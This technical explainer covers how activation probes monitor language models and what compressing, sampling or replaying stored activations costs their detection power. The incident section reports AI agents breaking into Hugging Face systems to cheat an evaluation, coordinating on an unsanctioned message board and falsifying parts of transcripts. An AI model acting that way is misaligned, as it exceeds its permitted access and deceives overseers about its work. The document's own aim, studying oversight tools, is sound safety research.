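# Compressing model activations for deployment monitoring: what survives projection, quantization and sketching

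## How activation monitors work and why their inputs might be stored

Activation monitoring supervises a language model by examining its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. AI developers train small classifiers, called probes, on these activations to detect conduct such as deception, or requests for help with a cyberattack. Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed their inputs. Those inputs take up a lot of space, however, and are no longer needed once the probe has produced its result. But a developer who later builds a better probe and wants to run it on last month's traffic needs them again. Developers can recompute the activations by running the stored text through the model again, which is known as replay, or they can store the activations in compressed form, which risks damaging the signal that the new probe depends on.

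### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to a running sum called the residual stream. An activation is the value of that sum for one token at one layer.

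Activations are long lists of numbers. In Beam, a language model from Reflection AI, each one has 5,120 numbers, and every token has a separate activation at every layer. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Beam that uses just one layer. Attention carries information forward, so an activation late in a text can reflect much of what came before it, and some probes judge a whole prompt from its last token's activation alone.

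### A linear probe by hand

The simplest probe is linear. It computes

score = w·x + b

where x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot stands for multiplying the matching coordinates and adding up the products.

For example, a probe with w = (1, −2, 0.5) and b = −1 gives the activation x = (2, 0, 2) a score of 1×2 + (−2)×0 + 0.5×2 − 1 = 2. If the next two tokens have activations (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), their scores are −2 and −3.

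The weights define one direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far x lies along it. The size of a compression error therefore does not determine how much it harms a probe. If compression changes x by (0.4, 0.2, 0), the score changes by 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, but an error of the same length, (0.2, −0.4, 0), raises the score by 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) trained probes by collecting activations from prompts with known labels and adjusting w and b until the scores fitted the labels as closely as possible. Some probes need far less data. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* built one from a single question, "Are you doing something dangerous?", by comparing the activations that followed the answers "yes" and "no". This probe almost perfectly separated coding prompts on which a model would write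 insecure code from prompts on which it would not. Researchers had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code, and Anthropic left open whether the method would work on deception that arose naturally.

### From token scores to a decision

A monitor usually gives one verdict on a text with many tokens. Pooling combines the per-token values into one. In the example above, the scores 2, −2 and −3 have a mean of −1 and a maximum of 2. A monitor that flags anything above zero would therefore flag the text under maximum pooling but not under mean pooling.

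For a linear probe, the mean of the scores equals the score of the mean activation. The three example activations average to (1, 2/3, 2/3), which the probe also scores as −1. A log could therefore keep one averaged vector per text without changing the result of a mean-pooled linear probe, but the maximum score can't be recovered from that average.

A monitor flags a text when the text's score is above a threshold. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it flags, and recall is the share of harmful texts that it flags. Suppose two harmful texts score 2 and 0.5, and three harmless ones score 1, −1 and −2. A threshold of zero flags both harmful texts and one harmless text, so recall is 100% and the FPR is one in three. Raising the threshold to 1.5 reduces the FPR to zero but also halves recall.

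AUROC is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The five texts above form six pairs of one harmful and one harmless text. The harmful text scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to a perfect ranking.

Separation, written d', is the distance between the mean scores of the two classes, measured in standard deviations of the score. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal width, d' determines all the other measures. The values below rely on that assumption and do not describe any particular probe.

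| Separation (d') | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 82% |

A fall in separation from 3 to 2 lowers the AUROC by only 0.06 but halves the recall at a 1% FPR. Monitors of live traffic have to work at low false positive rates because almost all of the traffic is harmless, so a compression method that barely lowers the AUROC may still greatly reduce recall in practice.

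Measurements on real monitors show the same gap between the two kinds of figure. Alfano and colleagues compared their probe with three language models that classified the text directly, using 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests. The probe had the highest AUROC, at 0.962, but all three language models did better over the range of false positive rates below 10%. On long records of AI agents at work, the same probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages when the researchers set its threshold to flag 5% of harmless validation records, and 65.0% when they set it to flag 1%.

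The same threshold can also give very different false positive rates on different datasets. With the 5% setting left unchanged, the probe flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions from one outside dataset and about 19% of harmless records from a red-teaming vendor, though the second figure is uncertain because the vendor's sample was small. Compression could plausibly shift scores in a similar way, and a threshold chosen on original activations would then need recalibrating on compressed ones.

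### Who runs probes on live traffic

Google DeepMind runs misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues describe the research behind them, which focused on detecting cyberattack requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their best probes performed about as well as a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the uncertain ones. The cascade used the language model on about 8% of prompts and had a lower error rate than either component alone, although the error bars were wide.

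Anthropic has also deployed cascades that start with a probe, according to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. In earlier work at the company, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes matched a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with virtually no additional computation.

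OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring system. The layers above are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. The public evidence concerns internal use, so it does not establish that OpenAI runs probes on customers' requests.

Few of these developers rely on the plain linear probe with mean pooling. In Alfano and colleagues' comparison, Anthropic's probe is linear but smooths its scores over neighboring tokens, while the Gemini probe and a design that OpenAI researchers published in November 2026 both use a small neural network followed by attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights depend on the activations. The linear probe is still the natural starting point, because the effect of a compression error on its score is easy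 to calculate.

### What serving software keeps today

A probe that runs during generation does not need an activation log. At each token, the probe for Beam reads an activation of 5,120 numbers, updates an internal memory of 128 numbers and produces one score. The software can then discard the activation.

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that works this way. An operator writes a short configuration file naming the layers, token positions and type of tensor (an array of numbers) that each probe needs. When the model reaches one of those points, the library copies the activation to the host computer's memory and passes it to the probe. The version for the serving engine vLLM copies activations as 32-bit numbers. Inline probes run before the next token appears and can stop the request, while asynchronous probes take activations from a queue as generation continues.

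Undercurrent can send probe signals and results to a file or a web address. The log is small because, for each tensor, it records only the shape and numeric type. An entry could show that a probe received a vector of 768 32-bit numbers, but it would not include their values. Khatri connects this choice to privacy, since activations derive from what users write.

Saving activations requires more disk space, and it can also be hard to capture the right tensor. For a common family of models, vLLM postpones one of the additions to the residual stream, so a simple hook on the layer's output captures the feed-forward block's contribution instead of the running sum. The error is about as large as the activation itself. Undercurrent performs the missing addition, and Khatri checked the result against a second backend. Without such a check, a logging system could store the wrong vectors for months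 before anyone tried to use them.

A monitor that can't keep up with the model also forces a choice between losing activations and slowing generation. Khatri attached a probe deliberately slowed to 100 milliseconds per activation and tried different rules for handling a full queue. Rules that discarded activations left generation unaffected but lost about half of the 1,008 activations in each run. A rule that made generation wait lost none but cut throughput by 53%. A slow storage system would presumably force the same choice. These tests used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a laptop processor. Khatri makes no claim about overhead on the graphics processors that serve large models, where copying activations to the host would take up a larger share of each step.

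### Reasons to keep more than the score

The simplest reason to store activations is that a useful probe may not exist yet when the traffic passes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) presented probes for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. An operator who wanted to apply these probes to traffic from July would need either the stored activations or a way to recompute them.

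A log of activations is useful only if it includes the ones a later probe takes as input. A probe's weights are specific to one model and, if the probe is linear, to one layer. The best layer can vary with the probe design. When Alfano and colleagues tried six designs on three layers of Beam, layer 26 did best in validation for some designs and layer 30 for others. Storing a single layer therefore limits the choice of later probes, even without compression. But the loss may be small. When Khatri trained toxicity probes on five layers of GPT-2, the AUROCs for the four deepest layers differed by at most about 0.02, which is within sampling error.

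Developers could also use stored activations to retrain a monitor on cases it missed. At its 5% setting, the Beam probe flagged nothing in 168 of 2,828 harmful records, and Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalized poorly to long ones. More training data may help. Alfano and colleagues saw detection improve without a clear plateau up to roughly a million labeled passages. They did this without an activation log, by running saved text, including text written by other models, through a frozen copy of Beam. If the text and the exact model are both still available, developers can replay the text to get activations for retraining, and a log is useful for that purpose only if it is cheaper or faster.

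Replay may fail after an incident. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, count understanding what happened after an incident as part of oversight, alongside tracking agents while they work. Two staff members of the evaluation organization METR and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, but they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that coordinated over several days on an unsanctioned message board. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and the message board as evidence. By Henry's account, METR found that agents had successfully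 falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale.

Investigators could not replay the transcripts through the model because it was out of reach, so stored activations would have been the only remaining record of its internal computation. Investigators could have labeled passages in the transcripts and perhaps trained a new probe on the matching activations. It is uncertain whether such a probe would have found anything. Henry cites Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with long agentic tasks. The incident also supports ordinary monitoring at least as strongly as it supports storing activations. OpenAI concluded that its current monitor of written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach if it had been running. Henry considers a full recording infeasible and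 prefers live probes for chosen concepts.

Finally, some misconduct may be visible only across many requests. Suppose each of an account's requests scores slightly high, with a separation of 0.3 from ordinary traffic. A single request is almost useless as evidence, with an AUROC of about 0.58. If the scores vary independently, averaging n of them multiplies the separation by the square root of n, so 100 requests give a separation of 3. Real requests from one user are not independent, so the gain would be smaller. This calculation also needs only stored scores, provided that the right probe was running at the time. An analyst needs stored activations to search old traffic for a pattern that no probe was measuring, for example by grouping similar activations.

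### How much does a probe lose?

For a given number of bytes per token, how much worse does a present or future probe perform on the stored version of an activation than on the original?

Logging is easy for a probe that already exists, because the log can store the probe's score in a few bytes. A slightly richer record could hold the features that the probe computes along the way. The Beam probe, for example, first reduces each activation from 5,120 numbers to 64 and still detects cyber misuse well. But training selected those 64 features for that one purpose, so they may be of little use to a later probe for deception.

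A future probe's weights, w, are unknown when the log is written, and no lossy method can protect every possible choice of w. If a method discards a direction completely, a probe that depends only on that direction will no longer work. A method can still keep the loss small for the probes that someone is likely to want, and much of the difference between methods comes from what each assumes about those probes.

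If compression adds random error to the score, independent of the score itself and of whether the case is harmful, the separation falls from d' to d'/√(1 + r). Here r is the variance of the error divided by the score's original variance within each class. With an original separation of 3 and r = 0.1, the separation falls to 2.86, and under the bell-curve assumption recall at a 1% FPR falls from 75% to 70%. With r = 1, the separation is 2.12 and recall is 42%. Errors that differ systematically between harmful and harmless cases can do more or less damage than this.

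The result also depends on how the developer trains the later probe. If it is trained on original activations and applied to compressed ones, any distortion directly affects the score. Training it on compressed activations instead lets the weights adapt to regular distortions, such as a constant shift or a change of scale, but cannot recover information that the compression removed. Kramár, Alfano and Khatri all report results for activations taken directly from the model, so their figures provide a baseline for measuring such losses. A test of compression would have to compare both kinds of probe against that baseline at the same false positive rate.

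## What full logging costs, and the alternatives to it

The size of an activation log depends on how many numbers each activation has, how many bytes each number takes, how many layers the log covers and how many tokens the model processes. If each activation has 8,192 numbers stored at 2 bytes each, logging one layer takes 16,384 bytes per token. At a trillion tokens a day, that is about 16.4 petabytes a day (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes), or about 6,000 petabytes a year. Logging all the layers of an 80-layer model would take about 1,300 petabytes a day.

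Text stored as token IDs takes 2 to 4 bytes per token, depending on the size of the model's vocabulary. At 4 bytes, a trillion tokens take 4 terabytes, 4,096 times less than one layer of activations. An activation compressed to 512 coordinates of 4 bits each takes 256 bytes, so a day's log takes 256 terabytes. How well a probe works at that size depends on the compression method.

### How many tokens there are to log

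A trillion tokens a day is realistic for one heavy user of AI but low for a large provider. *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026), a speech by Google's chief executive in May, put top companies' use at about a trillion tokens a day. Google's internal developer tools processed more than three trillion a day, and all its products processed more than 3.2 quadrillion a month, or about 107 trillion a day. Google's APIs alone have since reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). That is about 46 trillion a day, more than four times the level of a year earlier. Storing one layer's activations for all of those tokens would take 755 petabytes a day uncompressed, at 16,384 bytes per token, or 12 petabytes a day compressed to 256 bytes per token.

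These totals overstate how much there is to log, because agents repeatedly send the same text to a model. OpenRouter, which routes requests to many developers' models, handled 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November 2026. By that month, agents sent 79% of its tokens. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) describes agents re-reading their own work dozens or hundreds of times.

Suppose an agent makes 100 calls, and each call adds 1,000 tokens to a history that it sends in full every time. The model processes 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 = 5.05 million tokens, but the finished history has only 100,000. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so repeated tokens have the same activations each time, apart from rounding. The log can store them once, which shrinks it by a factor of about 50. The saving is smaller if the agent's software edits or shortens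 the history between calls, because every activation after the edit changes.

### Moving activations off the accelerator

An activation starts in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the accelerator (the chip that runs the model). To reach a disk, it has to move to the host computer and usually across a network as well. The load on these connections depends on how fast the accelerator works. The usual estimate is that, for each token, a model performs one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, meaning each weight it uses for that token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, uses this estimate and leaves out the extra work that attention does on long texts.

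A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token. An accelerator that sustains 400 trillion useful operations a second can process 2,000 tokens a second. At that rate, one layer produces 33 megabytes of activations a second. This is a small load for a connection between chip and host that carries tens of gigabytes a second. Saving activations from 80 layers would raise it to 2.6 gigabytes a second.

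The larger difficulty is storing the combined streams from thousands of accelerators. A trillion tokens a day averages 11.6 million a second, so the storage system has to write 190 gigabytes a second for one layer and 15 terabytes a second for 80. It also needs spare capacity for busy hours, or it will lose activations or slow generation, as in Khatri's tests.

Compressing activations on the accelerator, before the data moves, reduces the one-layer stream to about 3 gigabytes a second. This can add little computation. Multiplying an activation by a fixed matrix to reduce it from 8,192 coordinates to 512 takes 2 × 8,192 × 512, or about 8.4 million, operations, which is 0.004% of what the model already does for the same token.

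### Storing or regenerating training data

Teams that train probes already have to choose between storing activations and recomputing them. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend saving activations to disk, while Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic prefer to recompute them by running the model inside the training loop. In the Anthropic team's experience, the delays from moving activations out of high-bandwidth memory far outweighed the computation saved by storing them, but they report no bandwidth figures.

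Kramár and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of layers. Their probes read one layer, while Anthropic's read all of them, which multiplies both storage and loading time. But when Cunningham and colleagues tested probes for Claude Sonnet 4 on a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), Anthropic's all-layer probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, and probes on fewer layers did consistently worse.

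A rough calculation supports this explanation. Suppose storage delivers 2 gigabytes a second to each accelerator. The accelerator in the example above can regenerate activations for 2,000 tokens a second. At 16,384 bytes per token for each layer, storage can supply one layer of activations for 122,000 tokens a second, which is 61 times as fast. With 80 layers, storage can supply only about 1,500 tokens a second, so regenerating the activations is faster. The two methods are equally fast at about 61 layers. For a model with a tenth as many active parameters, which runs ten times as fast, they are equally fast at about six.

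The number of times a team reads the data also matters. Kramár and colleagues make 1,000 passes over the training set for each probe and used an automated search to try many probe designs, so running Gemini again for every pass would be wasteful. With the activations on disk, they can train probes on a single machine with a few of Google's TPU chips and evaluate them on ordinary processors, without loading the production model on either. Anthropic's team instead trains several versions of a probe at once on each batch of fresh activations, which spreads the computation across them.

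Even when only one layer is stored, at 16,384 bytes per token, a 100,000-token prompt takes 1.6 gigabytes. Kramár and colleagues found that limits on memory bandwidth made training on long prompts more than ten times as expensive as training on shorter ones, for similar results. They had to split their long-prompt evaluation data among many machines, and a custom loading system raised accelerator utilization about fivefold.

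Neither team was recording live traffic. Storing one layer's activations for a training set of a million 1,000-token passages takes 16 terabytes, a thousandth of what a service processing a trillion tokens a day would log daily. A team also reads its training set repeatedly, but may never read most of a traffic log. Applying Google DeepMind's advice to live traffic therefore requires a separate estimate of the price.

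### What each kind of record costs

A developer who wants to examine past traffic can store only the scores of existing probes, compressed activations, the text for replay, or activations for a random sample. The cost comparison here uses round, illustrative prices of $20 per terabyte per month for storage and $3 an hour for the accelerator described above. The resulting costs are proportional to these prices.

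Replaying a trillion tokens through the model with 100 billion active parameters takes 2 × 10²³ operations. That is 139,000 accelerator-hours, or 5,800 accelerators running for a day, and costs about $417,000, or 42 cents per million tokens. A probe that reads a layer halfway through the model would need about half the computation, since the replay can stop there. Very long texts would cost more per token because attention takes more computation as the text gets longer.

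Customers pay a higher price. Rijo links to a report that puts Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, at $2 per million tokens. Pichai said in May that a company processing a trillion tokens a day would save over $1 billion a year by moving 80% of its work from other frontier models to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which implies a price difference of more than $3.40 per million tokens. Such prices include the provider's margin and cover generating new text one token at a time. A replay is faster because it has the whole text in advance and can process many tokens in parallel.

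The table shows the cost of keeping one day's record, for a trillion tokens, for three months.

| Record | Size | Storage for three months | Applying a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probe score per token (2 bytes) | 2 TB | $120 | Impossible |
| Token identifiers (4 bytes) | 4 TB | $240 | $417,000 for a full replay |
| One layer, 1% random sample | 164 TB | $9,800 | Read the sample, which covers 1% of traffic |
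| One layer, compressed (256 bytes) | 256 TB | $15,400 | Read the log |
| One layer, uncompressed | 16,384 TB | $983,000 | Read the log |

On these assumptions, keeping a full layer uncompressed costs more than twice as much as replaying all the traffic, so it makes little sense where replay is possible. The compressed log costs 3.7% as much as a full replay, so it is cheaper if the developer would otherwise replay more than about one day's traffic in every 27. With a model of 10 billion active parameters, replay costs a tenth as much, and the log is cheaper only if the developer would otherwise replay more than a third of all traffic.

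Many investigations need to replay only a small part of a day's traffic. If the suspicious accounts make up 0.1% of it, replaying their traffic costs about $417. The case for a compressed log is strongest when a developer wants to run a new probe on all the traffic quickly. At 100 gigabytes a second, reading a day's log takes about 43 minutes, and applying a linear probe adds very little time. Replaying the full day's traffic in the same time would require nearly 200,000 accelerators.

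Scores are the smallest record. Cunningham and colleagues chose a moving average for the smoothing in Anthropic's production probe partly because it requires storing only one number between tokens. A log of every token's score lets the developer change the threshold or the pooling rule later. Adding probes widens the range of conduct the log covers, but the storage saving disappears at 128 probes, whose scores, at 2 bytes each, take 256 bytes per token, the same as the compressed activation.

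### Where replay fails

In principle, replay loses nothing, because a model's activations are a fixed function of its weights and the tokens it receives. A developer with the complete input and the same model can therefore recover everything a probe needs. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) proves that once the full input is known, the activations add no information about whether a case is harmful. A probe may still need less compute or detect harm more accurately than any text classifier the developer can train.

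Recomputing activations by replay requires the complete input, including the system prompt and any tool results, images and hidden reasoning, in the original order. That input may no longer exist, because a provider may have agreed not to keep a customer's text or may have to delete it after a set period. Similar rules could apply to activations. Storing token identifiers is safer than storing readable text, because a model sometimes splits a word into different tokens than the tokenizer would, and replaying the text would then give the model a different sequence.

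The model may be gone as well. The weights are easy to store, since a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each take 2 terabytes, half as much as one day of token identifiers in the table. Keeping the model usable is harder, because it needs the right software, suitable hardware and any changes the developer made for serving. Developers also replace models quickly. By Rijo's account, Google released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, 2026 and announced Gemini 4 Carbon 15 days later. Outside investigators may also lack access to the model, as METR's team did after the Hugging Face break-in.

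Even with the same text and weights, a replay may not reproduce the original numbers exactly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, only even whole numbers can be represented between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding a second 1 does the same. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. Accelerators usually add in a more precise format, which makes the differences much smaller but does not remove them. The order of additions can depend on the chip type and on how many other requests the software processes at the same time, and a replay is unlikely to match both.

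Small numerical differences between the original and replayed activations should matter little for most probes. Suppose the differences are random and shift the score by 10% of its standard deviation within each class, which would be a large numerical error. In the formula for added noise, r is then 0.01, and a separation of 3 falls only to 2.985. A few texts close to the threshold would cross it. The effect could be greater in models that send each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks, because a tiny difference can occasionally change which subnetwork processes a token. A change in numerical precision between serving and replay is also more worrying, since it could shift many scores in the same direction.

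Two precautions limit the damage. The developer should feed the model the recorded tokens instead of having it generate its answer again, because one different word would change everything after it. If the log includes the probe's original scores, the developer can also run the same probe during the replay and compare the results. This would immediately reveal a wrong layer or model version. It would also measure the numerical differences directly, which matters because the estimate above comes from theory, not from tests on deployed probes.

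### Logging a random sample

Sampling reduces the cost of any type of record in proportion to the fraction of texts logged, but it misses most individual events. If a developer logs a random 1% of texts, the chance of logging at least one of n harmful texts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 1% for a single harmful text and 63% for 100, and it reaches 95% at 299. The developer must also recognize the harmful texts that are logged. With a probe that has 75% recall, the chance of catching at least one of the 100 falls to 53%.

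The calculation assumes that the log selects each text independently. If it selects whole accounts instead, and all 100 harmful texts come from one account, the chance of logging any of them is 1%, although a selected account comes with its full history. Selecting individual requests will capture something from most large campaigns, but has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of capturing both of two related requests. For agents, whose misconduct may unfold over many steps, sampling whole tasks is probably better.

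A sample is much better suited to measuring how often a monitor flags ordinary traffic. Anthropic's first paper on its jailbreak classifiers, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations and found that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is only about 19 conversations, so chance alone could move the figure by roughly 0.2 points either way. Monitors that flag less traffic need larger samples. A later system described by Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of production traffic over a month, and at that rate 5,000 conversations would contain two or three flags.

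Setting a threshold also requires a minimum number of harmless cases. If a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases, Gao calculates that m must be at least 59 to give 95% confidence that the false positive rate is no more than 5%. The same formula gives 299 for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Repeated attempts at one task do not count as independent cases, so a test may not provide enough. One of Gao's experiments with web agents had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, too few to certify even a 10% rate. Live traffic provides many more texts. If the average text has 1,000 tokens, a 1% sample of a trillion tokens contains ten million texts, although someone still has to establish which of them are harmless.

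A developer can combine a random sample with a record of the texts that an existing probe flags as suspicious. The first-stage probe in Anthropic's production system sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. At a trillion tokens a day, storing one layer's activations for that share would take about 900 terabytes a day uncompressed, or 14 terabytes compressed. The flagged texts would help improve the existing monitor, but they can't replace the random sample because they would underrepresent any misconduct that the probe doesn't detect.

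The developer could also use a random sample of full activations to test a compressed log, by running a new probe on both versions of the same texts and comparing the scores. A sample of 0.01% would still contain 100,000 texts and take up less than 2 terabytes a day.

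## Random projection

The simplest way to shorten an activation is to multiply it by a fixed matrix of random numbers. This is attractive for logging activations because the developer doesn't need training data or have to guess what later probes will look for. But random projection treats all directions alike, and probes work well on the projected activations only if the original activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

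### Drawing the matrix and scoring the log

Suppose an activation x has d numbers and the log has room for k numbers per token. The developer draws a matrix R with k rows and d columns, in which every entry is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1/k. The log stores Rx, a vector of k numbers, with the same R for every token. The log doesn't need to store R, because a computer can regenerate it from a short seed. The 256-byte record in the cost estimates also requires rounding the stored numbers.

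A developer can apply a linear probe to this log in two ways. A frozen probe keeps the weights w from training on the original activations, and the developer multiplies them by the same R and computes (Rw)·(Rx) + b. A retrained probe has k new weights, fitted to labeled examples of Rx.

The frozen score only estimates w·x. In the earlier example, w = (1, −2, 0.5) and x = (2, 0, 2), so w·x = 3. With k = 2, R has two rows of random signs, each divided by √2. If the rows have the signs (+, +, +) and (+, −, +), the score is (Rw)·(Rx) = (−0.5 × 4 + 3.5 × 4)/2 = 6. If they have the signs (+, +, −) and (+, −, −), the score is 0. Each row gives a rough estimate of w·x, and the score is the average of k such estimates. Averaged over all possible matrices, the score is exactly 3, but when k is small, the score from any one matrix can be far off.

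### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

The classic justification for random projection is a result about distances that William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published in 1984. For any n points and any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, there is a linear map R to k dimensions, with k proportional to ln(n)/ε², such that

(1 − ε)|x − y|² ≤ |Rx − Ry|² ≤ (1 + ε)|x − y|²

for every pair of points x and y. The original length d does not appear in the formula for k. A random R satisfies the condition with high probability, as Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021), in *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma, Linear and Nonlinear Random Projections, Random Fourier Features*, show in three steps. The squared distance is right on average. The chance that one pair misses the tolerance is at most 2e^(−k(ε² − ε³)/4). Adding up that chance over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs bounds the chance that any pair misses it.

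For a million activations and a 1% chance of any failure, this bound requires k to be about 14,300 at ε = 0.1, which is more than the 8,192 numbers in the original activation, so the guarantee allows no compression. At ε = 0.5, it requires about 1,030. The typical error is much smaller than the bound. With k = 1,024, the squared distance between a given pair is typically off by about 4.4%.

A probe computes an inner product, w·x, so it needs a version of the lemma for inner products. *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* (Haris and Onak, 2025) gives one for n vectors of length at most 1. If k is at least 12 ln(n)/(ε² − ε³), all the inner products stay within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − 1/n. For longer vectors, the permitted error grows to ε|w||x|, and *Time and Memory Trade-off of KV-Cache Compression in Tensor Transformer Decoding* (Chen, Li and colleagues,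 2025) uses this form. For a million vectors, Haris and Onak's condition requires k to be at least 1,119 for every ε below 1, so it gives no guarantee for a log with 512 numbers per token. These bounds cover the worst case over all pairs at once. For one probe, the typical error is a better guide, and it has an exact formula.

### The error in one score

If the entries of R follow a bell curve, the frozen score has an error with mean zero and variance

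(|w|²|x|² + (w·x)²)/k.

The numerator is the variance of the estimate from a single row, and averaging k independent rows divides it by k. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many numbers.

Suppose w has length 1, x has length 100 and k is 1,024. Unless w·x is very large, the error has a standard deviation of about 100/√1,024, or 3.1. If the probe's scores normally vary by about 1 within each class, an error of that size would obscure them.

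Activations from the same layer often share a large average, μ, which adds to |x|, and so to this error, but does not distinguish one text from another. If subtracting μ reduces the length from 100 to 30, the error falls to 0.94. The developer can subtract μ even after writing the log, because R(x − μ) = Rx − Rμ, and can add the exact value of w·μ back to the score. Without the subtraction, the error from μ shifts every score by the same amount, which leaves the AUROC unchanged but could make a threshold chosen on the original activations unreliable.

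Unlike ordinary measurement noise, the projection error is similar for tokens with similar activations. R is fixed and (Rw)·(Rx) = (RᵀRw)·x, where Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns exchanged, so scoring the log is the same as scoring every token's original activations with the weights RᵀRw instead of w. When d is 8,192 and k is 512, these weights are typically about four times as long as w and point about 76 degrees away from it.

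Averaging over a text therefore removes only part of the error. Suppose that, after the overall mean is subtracted, every token in a text shares a component of length 30 that reflects the text's subject, and each token also has an independent component of length 60. With k = 1,024, the error for one token is about 2.1. Averaging 100 tokens reduces it to 0.96, but averaging a million still leaves 0.94, the error on the shared component. Using a different R for each token would make the errors independent, so averaging would keep reducing them. But the developer would have to regenerate the matrices to score the log, and could no longer train one ordinary probe directly on the stored vectors.

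### How a projection can keep distances and lose the signal

A probe has to detect a small, consistent difference between two classes amid much larger variation. Random projection can preserve the distances between activations almost perfectly and still make that difference undetectable.

Suppose activations have d = 8,192 dimensions and, within each class, vary independently in every direction with a standard deviation of 1. If the class means are 6 apart, giving a separation d' of 6, two activations are typically √(2 × 8,192) = 128 apart when they come from the same class and 128.14 apart when they come from different classes. Projection to k = 512 changes each distance by about 3%, or 4 units. That is a good result by the standard of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, but the change is nearly 30 times the 0.14 difference between same-class and different-class distances.

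The separation falls because the projection maps 8,192 dimensions of noise into 512. R keeps the overall length of the noise about the same, so each of the 512 stored coordinates has about 16 times as much variance. The standard deviation of the noise in any direction therefore rises from 1 to about 4. The distance between the class means stays at about 6, so the separation falls to about 6/4 = 1.5.

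Retraining cannot undo this. The best linear probe has a squared separation of ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary within a class. With equal noise of variance σ² in all directions, this is |Δ|²/σ². After projection, the best retrained probe has

ΔᵀRᵀ(RRᵀ)⁻¹RΔ/σ²,

which is the squared length of the part of Δ that lies within the k dimensions spanned by the rows of R, divided by σ². A random set of k dimensions contains on average k/d of the squared length of any vector. The squared separation therefore falls by a factor of k/d, and the separation by its square root.

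With k/d = 1/16, the separation falls from 6 to 1.5. This lowers the AUROC from above 0.999 to about 0.86, and recall at a 0.1% false positive rate from 99.8% to about 6%. The cyber-misuse probe for Beam has an AUROC of 0.962 before compression, which corresponds to a separation of only about 2.5 if the scores are normally distributed. Under the same assumption of equal noise, compression to a sixteenth would lower its AUROC to about 0.67.

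A concept very easy to detect in the original activations can still be detected after the same loss. A separation of 20 falls to 5, which still gives 97% recall at a 0.1% FPR. On the original activations, probes with separations of 6 and 20 both have AUROCs that round to 1.000, so a near-perfect AUROC does not indicate how much compression a probe can tolerate.

### When low effective rank rescues the method

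Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a study of hallucination probes, found that only 97 to 184 directions covered 95% of the variance in its activations. Random projection can work much better when variance is concentrated like this, because it mixes less noise into each projected coordinate.

For a frozen probe, what matters is the total variance T of the activations within a class compared with V, the variance along the probe's own direction. The added noise, as a fraction of the score's original variance, is

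r = (T/V + 1)/k,

and the separation falls from d' to d'/√(1 + r), as for any independent error. With equal noise in every direction, T/V is d, which brings back the bad result above. If T/V is 100, r is only about 0.2 at k = 512.

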